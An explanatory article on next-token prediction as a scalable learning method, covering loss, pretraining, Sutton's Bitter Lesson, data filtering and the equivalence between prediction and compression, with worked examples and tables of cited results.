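# Next-token prediction on text as a general learning method that scales with computation

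## Next-token prediction, the bitter lesson and the argument that joins them

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction. A model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage, and with some further training it can answer questions, translate and write software.

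Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace next-token prediction to the late 1940s and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and corrected each wrong guess, to measure how much information English carries. Between 1975 and 1985, Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM coined the term "language model" for programs that counted how often short sequences of words occur. Neural networks later replaced these programs, and in 2019 researchers began giving neural language models tasks by typing them in.

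Researchers disagree about how far a method as simple as next-token prediction can go. Much of the disagreement is about Richard Sutton's short essay on the history of AI, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), and whether language models are an example of what it recommends.

### Tokens and the chain rule

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

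In the technical sense, a language model is any system that takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The network first scores each word, giving 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

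These single-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) means the probability of the third token given the first two. The rule is an identity and holds for any sequence whatever. So working one token at a time costs nothing in principle: a model with the right probabilities at every step would also have the right probabilities for every sentence, proof or novel.

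To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. A model that generates a sequence this way, with each element conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive. Drawing from the unadjusted probabilities works badly because the many unlikely tokens together have enough probability to put odd words into the text. Developers therefore usually adjust the draw to favour likelier tokens.

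### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. For language models that number is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for it, and lower is better. Suppose that a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the unit of loss is the bit:

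| Actual token | Probability from the model | Cost (−log₂ of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The total is 6 bits and the average is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, here 2² = 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at each step. The chain rule gives the same result, since the probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. Many published figures use natural logarithms instead, as Raschka (2026) does when explaining the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The average loss in the example is then about 1.39, and the perplexity is still 4, since e^1.39 ≈ 4.

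The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gave the actual token a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that token would be about 10 bits, more than for the three tokens above combined. Over a long text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so overconfident predictions don't reduce it.

Even a perfect model would not reach a loss of zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The loss that no predictor can remove is called the irreducible loss. Players of Shannon's game need the most corrections at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations make sense. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity scores are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, because perplexity is an average per token.

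### Pretraining and the transformer

The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, amounts to playing Shannon's game with a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. At each position in a text, the network predicts the next token and the training program computes the loss. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

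Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. Learning from targets that the data supply is called self-supervised learning. During training, the network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even where it would have guessed different ones. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes training different from use, because the finished model generates text by building on its own output, including its mistakes.

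Almost all current models use the transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes to roughly represent the token's meaning during training. These lists pass through a stack of identically designed layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, one attention component links "her" back to "she" in a sentence about a woman and "the damage to her home". A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the list at each position yields scores for the possible next tokens. Because no position receives information from later ones, a single pass over a text gives a prediction and a training signal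 at every position.

### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Both are reasonable ways to continue a document, but they don't help the user.

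Post-training, which covers all later training, deals with this problem. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on instructions paired with good responses, and the loss counts only the response tokens. Developers then train the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the one that people (or another model) rated higher. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises. This last stage is especially useful for models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

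According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The division is surely less clear in practice, but it is a useful warning. The systems people use have been through both stages, so an impressive result from one of them is not automatically evidence for next-token prediction on text alone.

A base model can also learn without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. It often does a task better after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Its weights stay the same, and the improvement disappears when the conversation ends.

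### Sutton's essay

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. He claims in the essay that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective, "and by a large margin". He explains this by the falling cost of computing. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computation looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in expert knowledge. A little later, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

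The argument is based on four cases, the first two of which are chess and Go. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game were dismayed, and objected that people didn't play by brute force. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when the winning approach combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.

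In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning has since used even more computation and even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges, cylinders and other hand-picked features. Modern networks replace these with only convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image, and a few related assumptions.

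In each case, according to Sutton, human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers who supplied it. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that scaled up search or learning. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only "the meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

This argument from history is fairly loose. The essay contains no measurements, and its author picked the cases. The "long run" also has no fixed length, so a defender can always answer a failure by asking for more time. Go, for example, took two decades longer than chess. Convolution is itself a human insight about images, which suggests the lesson is a matter of degree. Still, the pattern in the four cases is hard to dismiss, and three tests for a learning method follow from it.

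The first test is that the method builds in little knowledge of its domain. A prior, or inductive bias, is an assumption about the data that a model or training method carries before seeing any. Every method has some priors, so the test doesn't require having none. It also allows sophisticated design. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton was happy to have "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation.

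Second, the method has to keep improving as computation grows, even when there is already a lot of it. Early gains are weak evidence of this, because hand-written knowledge also produced early gains.

The remaining test is whether the method works across domains. The essay states this test less directly than the other two, but it praises "general purpose methods", and its argument depends on search and learning having succeeded in fields with little in common.

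Many people cite the essay in support of language models. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) compares its status among leading language-model researchers to that of a biblical text. Sutton himself is doubtful, and told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

### The case in five steps

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that supporters see language models as the only scalable way anyone has found to use enormous amounts of computation to learn about the world. The full argument has five steps. The link between prediction and compression is mathematical, but most of the rest depends on what happens when people train real models, so evidence can count against it.

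1. Little is built in. Designers choose a network, a way of cutting text into tokens and a body of text, but they write in no grammar, dictionary or list of facts. Whatever the trained model contains of these, it learned. The obvious objection is that people wrote the text, and that other people selected and cleaned it. Supporters have to show that learning from human writing differs from having experts put their knowledge in by hand.

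2. Text supplies its own training signal, in vast amounts. Every token in every document is a question that comes with its answer, so the number of lessons grows with the amount of text and not with the number of people available to label it. Dolma, an open collection of English text, holds three trillion tokens. This is the least controversial step as a description of the past. It is less secure as a forecast, because people have written only so much.

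3. Better prediction is better compression, and compression means finding structure. In the worked example, the token with probability 1/8 cost 3 bits, and with a suitable code that is also roughly the space needed to store it. A model with a lower loss can therefore squeeze the same text into a smaller file. If the text is new to the model, so that memory alone cannot help, the saving must come from regularities that the model has picked up. The mathematics does not specify which regularities those are, or whether anybody would call them understanding.

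4. That structure includes tasks, the world and minds. Jurafsky and Martin offer some sentences to complete. "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and a sentence that asks for the author of *A Room of One's Own* calls for a fact about literature. Web pages also contain translations, summaries and questions with answers, so a good predictor of web pages has to do some translating, summarising and answering. Supporters go further. Writers have beliefs and aims and describe a world that behaves in regular ways, so the best predictions should need a world model, an internal representation of the state of things and how it changes. Critics reply that predicting what people write is a different thing from predicting what will happen. The same pressure can also teach a model things that nobody wants, such as that a professor is always "he".

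5. All this improves with computation. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate the loss to model size, amount of data or computation, and OpenAI's figures, which Raschka discussed in November 2026, show its newer base models still getting better at predicting unseen code. A falling loss is only part of what the step requires. Useful abilities have to improve along with it, and the improvement has to survive a shortage of new human text.

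## How much human design does the method contain?

The case for next-token prediction begins with the claim that its designers build in very little. They still have to make several choices before a training run starts:

| Choice | What designers fix | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Layers in which each position can draw on all earlier ones | Any earlier token may matter, and the same rules apply at every position |
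| Position information | A signal for each token's place or its distance from others | Order matters |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary of frequent character strings | Frequent strings make useful units |
| Objective | The average log probability of the next token | Every token counts equally |
| Optimiser | A rule for turning errors into weight changes, often one called Adam | Nothing specific to text |
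| Data | Sources, filters and proportions | Some text is more worth learning from |

Apart from the data, these choices contain hardly anything about language. Position information is necessary because attention alone treats earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The tokenizer is built by counting, though it looks more like linguistics. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, without being given any rules about where roots end and suffixes begin.

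Older language software contained much more human design. Its designers wrote grammars and the parsers that used them to work out the structure of each sentence. Later parsers learned from treebanks, collections of sentences whose structure linguists had marked by hand. Other programs had a theory of documents built into their mathematics. For example, latent Dirichlet allocation, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) mention in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. Neural networks have since replaced it.

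### Targets without labels

The older methods also needed people to supply the right answers. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s, has about 1.3 million training images in its standard version, each with a label that people checked. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Each token is a prediction target, so the corpus has roughly three million targets for every ImageNet label. Its makers selected it from web pages containing 240 trillion tokens.

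The ratio of tokens to labels exaggerates the difference, because many tokens are almost certain in advance, while a label that picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories can carry about 10 bits. But even if a model learned only a hundredth as much from an average token as from a label, it could still learn 30,000 times as much from the corpus as from the labels.

People wrote the text for other purposes, unlike an expert who writes rules for a chess program. The designers of a language model don't need to understand a page on tax law or organic chemistry to train on it. To add a subject, they need more text and computation but don't need a new theory of the subject.

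### How much the architecture matters

The method would owe a lot to human ingenuity if its success depended on the exact design of the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the network's shape while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

The type of network mattered more. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. In the same experiments, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a 1,024-token context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones. This is probably because a transformer can access any earlier token directly, while an LSTM can use only what is still in its memory. The transformer's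 advantage therefore came from removing a restriction, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

The gap between LSTMs and transformers also seems to widen with computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the later refinements they tested individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together these refinements hardly changed how fast the loss fell as training grew. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they warn that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

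Other alternatives to the standard transformer have had trouble scaling too. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. For each architecture they fitted a line to performance against computation, where a steeper slope means a bigger benefit from scale:

| Architecture | Main difference from the standard transformer | Slope, pretraining | Slope, later tasks |
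|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Evolved Transformer | An automated search chose the design | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Performer | Cheaper, approximate attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ALBERT | All layers share one set of weights | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the standard transformer on some tasks when both were tiny, but fell behind at larger sizes. A researcher who compared them only at small scale could have picked the one that scales worse, much as early results favoured hand-written knowledge in Sutton's examples. These models read a whole input before writing an output, so the exact slopes may not carry over to today's next-token predictors.

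Architectures other than the transformer also work. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, over 672 training runs and models of up to 7 billion parameters. At equal computation, xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range. It needs less computation to combine information from different positions, which leaves more for a larger network. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and they compared it with an older transformer design, Llama 2. Still, the result suggests that next-token prediction needs an architecture that uses computation well, and that more than one architecture does.

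### Why some prior is unavoidable

A more basic objection is that no method can learn without assumptions. The computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved precise versions of this claim, called the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. Averaged over every possible yes-or-no problem, with equal weight on each, every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right. For example, suppose a program has seen the bits 010101 and has to predict the next one. If it continues the pattern by guessing 0, it is right for one of the two possible seven-bit sequences that begin this way and wrong for the other.

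Any method that does better in practice must therefore have assumptions that fit the world. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) makes the related argument that induction of any kind needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started, so machine learning does not let scientists draw conclusions without theory.

Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorems but deny that each field therefore needs its own specially designed learner. Their answer turns on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nearly all possible data are patternless by this measure. For strings of n bits,

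P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

where K(x) is the complexity of a random string x, and k is the number of bits saved. With k = 21, the formula means that at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody can learn and nobody needs to. Real data have patterns, so a single preference for simple patterns could serve in many fields.

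Several experiments suggest that neural networks have this preference. In one, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column. A small convolutional network learned to classify the rows well, even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and in these images they were not. In another, they generated ten-symbol sequences with untrained copies of GPT-2 that had random weights. Simple, repetitive sequences came up far more often than they would by chance, and training on text made the preference stronger.

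This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch objection, but it has limits. The experiments on sequences use toy problems, and a preference for simplicity doesn't explain why one network beats another. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which rules out some algorithms that are very simple to write down. The reply does show that needing some prior is different from needing expert knowledge of each field, and only the second would count against the bitter lesson.

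Cranmer argued in 2025 that well-chosen priors, or expert knowledge built into a model, still help in science. For example, a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. A network with this symmetry built in doesn't have to learn it, so it needs fewer examples, which matters when each one requires an expensive experiment. The symmetry is also exact, so building it in won't limit the network as it trains on more data. A hand-written grammar only approximates how people write, and a model with enough text can do better without it.

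### Human judgement in the data

The most serious objection is that designers have moved their knowledge from the program into the training data. Raw web pages include menus, spam and machine-generated gibberish, and developers discard most of the pages. Kaplan and colleagues used pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, in effect relying on those users to judge which pages were worth including.

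More recent corpora go through several filters. Mohri and colleagues tested some of these, including a rule that a page must contain at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "with". In their sample, this rule alone removed about half the text. The full set of hand-written rules left 13%, and the complete procedure for DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and applies a learned quality filter, left 2.1%.

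The learned filter described in *DataComp-LM* (2024) is a small program that scores pages by their resemblance to a set of good examples. These examples are answers that Reddit users voted to the top of a forum for simple explanations, along with AI-written instructions and responses. As a result, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the filter favours question-and-answer text over the prose of books or encyclopedias. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a filter of this type appeared to have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality.

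These choices have a large effect, at least on small models. In a September 2026 study, Dwarkesh Patel and Han tried to separate progress in data from progress in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe (the network design, optimiser and settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They combined different recipes and corpora in training runs of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, then scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

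One study measured progress by how much less computation a newer model recipe or corpus needed to match an older one. At the largest compute budget, newer corpora reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so the newer corpora helped old recipes as well as new ones.

The extra size of the newer corpora can hardly explain the gain. By the common rule of about 22 tokens per parameter, an efficient run at the largest budget uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already had about 9 billion. The improvement must have come mainly from the choice of training text, which suggests that the method still depends on human judgement.

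There are good reasons not to apply the ratio to the largest models. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining at the frontier, 50 million times the largest budget in the study. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so they gain more from careful selection. The comparison also begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it omits the most important change of architecture. Patel and Han add that many later improvements to models made very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot show. The results also depend on the test questions. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the questions favored models trained on ordinary English web prose.

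### When filtering is a general method

Filtering counts as built-in knowledge when a person decides what good text looks like and the rule stays the same no matter how much computation is available. One example is the rule that a page must contain common English words. It depends on a fact about English and would discard good pages in Chinese.

Filtering is closer to a general method when developers use experiments to decide which text to keep. They can train small models on several candidate corpora and use the corpus that produces the best model for the large run. *DataDecide* (2025) studies how reliably such small experiments predict the ranking of corpora at larger scale. The procedure is a form of search that improves with more computation and could work for a language or subject the developers know nothing about. Some human judgement remains, since people choose the tests that define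 "best". If the tests are multiple-choice questions about school subjects, the search will select text that resembles lessons.

In a stricter test, Mohri and colleagues checked whether filtering still helps when computation is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text, then trained models of different sizes on the original sample and each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. The smallest models did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. But with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited from added pages whose words were in random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

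From runs on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, the researchers estimate that at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the frontier estimate above, training on the full 240 trillion would start to give better results than training on a corpus filtered by hand-written rules. This is a very long extrapolation, and it does not cover the stricter learned filter. If it is even roughly right, though, today's filters are a way of coping with limited computation, and their value should fall as computation grows, which would make them a fairly typical case of the bitter lesson.

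A large model can learn to separate gibberish from ordinary prose, but a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough web pages said so. On four academic subjects they checked, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, so falsehoods may be a small problem for well-documented facts. Where most pages are wrong, more computation would not help, and someone would still have to decide which pages to trust.

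## Why predicting a text is the same as compressing it

If designers build so little knowledge of language into a model, something in its training must explain what it learns. Supporters of next-token prediction usually say this is compression, the third step of their argument.

A theorem with a short proof shows that a good predictor and a good compressor are nearly the same thing. The explanation also relies on the conjecture that compressing human writing well enough produces intelligence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes this conjecture as a prevailing view. Nobody has proved it, so the case for it depends on experiments.

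### How a prediction becomes a smaller file

A lossless compressor rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore it exactly. It saves bits by giving likely content short codes and unlikely content long ones. If a model assigns a token probability p, the token's ideal code is −log₂ p bits long, which is also the model's loss on that token.

A token with probability 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but giving each token its own code uses at least one bit per token. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

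The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. For the three-token text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval might shrink like this:

| After token | Probability from the model | Interval | Width |
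|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 23/64 to 24/64 | 1/64 |

The width of the final interval is the probability of the whole text, 1/64. Any number in that interval identifies the text, so the encoder uses one that is short in binary. Here the six digits 010111 are enough, because the numbers from 23/64 to 24/64 all begin 0.010111 in binary. The total loss is also six bits. Most intervals don't line up with binary fractions, so the code for the whole text can be up to two bits longer than the total loss.

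The decoder runs the same model. It finds the piece of the interval that contains the number, outputs that piece's token, and runs the model again to get the next set of pieces. Because the decoder needs its own copy of the model, a full count of the compressed size must include that copy.

Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, which is the average of −log₂ of the true probabilities. A model with the wrong probabilities needs more:

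average bits = H + KL

where H is the entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 3/4 chance of heads pays 0.42 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails. That averages 1.21 bits, when 1 bit was possible. Training can't change H, so it lowers the loss by lowering KL. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) put it in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the people who train language models are already using a maximum-compression objective.

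### How many bits English needs

Prediction can compress a text even when the predictor is a person. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), recorded a round of his guessing game by writing a dash for each character that the player guessed correctly and the right letter for each wrong guess. For the words "the room was not very light", the record was:

`----ROO------NOT-V-----I---`

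The player guessed 89 of the passage's 129 characters correctly. The record gives a letter only where a guess was wrong, but Shannon pointed out that an identical twin of the player could restore the rest by making the same guesses. In arithmetic coding, the decoder's copy of the model has the twin's role.

In another version, the player guessed each character until they got it right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters. Shannon used counts like these to estimate the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies reduces this to 4.14 bits, and accounting for the frequencies of three-letter sequences reduces it to about 3.3. When the player knew the previous 100 characters, the estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, so an ideal code would need only about a quarter of the space.

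Computers took a long time to get close to this. At IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, predicted each word from the two before it, using counts from 583 million words. In July 2026, Greene, in *Compression and Intelligence*, measured several models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on news articles published about a year after the models were, so the models could not have memorised the articles. Greene also measured gzip, a common program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies.

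| Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies | Printed English | 4.14 |
| gzip | News from 2026 | 3.03 |
| Counts of three-word sequences | Varied prose from 1961 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | News from 2026 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | News from 2026 | 0.60 |

Greene's figures are per byte, which is nearly the same as per character for English. The texts and character sets differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful. News is also fairly predictable, but the larger Qwen3 model needed 1.87 bits on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is full of invented words.

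The table also gives a reason to doubt the conjecture, since most of the available compression evidently takes no understanding. Nobody thinks gzip is intelligent. Brown and colleagues called their own method "almost moronic" as linguistics because it ignores meaning and everything more than two words back, yet it needed about 60% fewer bits than a simple code based on character frequencies.

Supporters can accept this, because their claim is about what it takes to compress text further. Most long sequences of words are too rare for counts to be useful, so a better compressor has to use something else. Some of the savings between 1.75 and 0.6 bits probably come from longer stock phrases. Others should come from grammatical agreement across a long sentence, the topic of the passage or a fact stated a page earlier. If understanding helps with compression, it would be in this range.

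### Why gzip is a poor predictor

People often say that any compressor is also a predictor, since a code of L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L). Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip. They added each possible next byte to the data so far, compressed the result, and treated the bytes that gave shorter files as more probable. Half-hidden photographs completed this way were much noisier than those completed by a language model.

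Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain why the conversion can go wrong. They prove that next-token predictors are equivalent to monotone compressors, whose codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts. Arithmetic coding has this property. Converting a predictor into a monotone compressor adds at most 2 bits per text, and the reverse conversion adds none.

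Other compressors can do far better than any practical next-token predictor, provided that one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, a file might contain a million pseudorandom digits followed by the short key that generated them. A compressor that reads the whole file first can store only the key and regenerate the digits later. A next-token predictor has to encode the digits before it reaches the key, when they still look random, so it uses as many bits as it would for truly random digits. The theorem therefore applies to compression in reading order.

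### The shortest program

The limit on compressing a particular file is the length of the shortest program that prints it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. This length reflects even patterns that no count of words or letters could find. For example, gzip can't detect the pattern in a million digits of π, but a few lines of code can print them.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It combines every predictor that a computer program could implement, and gives shorter programs more weight:

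S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that predictor q gives to the data x, and ℓ(q) is the length of q's program in bits. The sum includes every predictor, so it can't be smaller than any single term. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The total loss of Solomonoff's mixture exceeds that of any predictor q by at most the length of q's program. If the best predictor of English takes a billion bits to write down, then over a trillion tokens the mixture would do worse by at most a thousandth of a bit per token on average, even though it started with no knowledge of English.

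No computer can run this method. Finding the shortest program means testing the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and there is no general procedure for identifying which ones. People often reply, reasonably, that training only has to move towards the ideal, but a theorem about the ideal compressor doesn't automatically hold for an approximation.

### Sutskever's argument about unlabelled data

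Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied this theory to pretraining in a 2023 talk, *An Observation on Generalization*. In supervised learning, a fairly simple model that does well on enough labelled examples is mathematically guaranteed to do well on new ones from the same source. Learning from unlabelled data has no such guarantee, because developers train a model to do one thing, such as predict web pages, but want it to do another, such as answer questions well.

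Sutskever's explanation involves two files. X is a huge collection of unlabelled text, and Y contains data for the task that matters. Compressed separately, they might take up 1,000 and 10 megabytes. A good compressor that receives both files can use patterns in X to shorten Y, and might need only 1,004 megabytes for the pair. The 6 megabytes saved are a measure of the structure that the files share. For Kolmogorov complexity, the relation is

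K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X)

up to a small logarithmic term, where K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. The best compression of the two files together therefore already makes the best possible use of X for Y. If X is pure noise it won't help, but then no other method could have made it useful.

Finally, Sutskever treats a neural network as a small computer, and its training as a search for a short program that fits the data. On this view, pretraining is a rough version of ideal compression. This would explain results such as OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron", which emerged in a network that had only learned to predict product reviews.

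*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that restates the argument formally, points out that the theory ignores running time. With unlimited computation, developers could train a new model on X and Y together for every task. Instead, they pretrain on X and then train briefly on Y, which is a crude substitute. Training is also not guaranteed to find a program anywhere near the shortest one.

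A more basic problem is that the equation can fail for a learner with limited time, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Suppose that X is the product of two 1,000-digit primes and Y is the pair of primes. In Kolmogorov's theory, Y contains almost no additional information once X is known, because a very short program can find the primes by trying every possible divisor. No existing computer could finish running that program, so X is no practical help in finding Y even though it contains all the information needed. Sutskever's argument is best read as a reason to expect that pretraining can help with other tasks. Experiments are needed to show how much it does.

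### Text models that compress images and sound

If compressing one large body of data teaches general patterns, the resulting model should be able to compress other kinds of data as well. Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with Chinchilla, a family of language models trained on web pages, books and code. They combined the models with arithmetic coding and compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs and recorded speech. The models saw 2,048 bytes at a time and received no further training. These are some of the compressed sizes, as percentages of the original:

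| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, an image format | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer trained only on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Surprisingly, the largest Chinchilla model compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, even though it is a text model. The paper's abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4% of the original for photographs and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than the figures in its detailed results. PNG dates from the 1990s, so the comparison doesn't show that language models beat the best image compressors.

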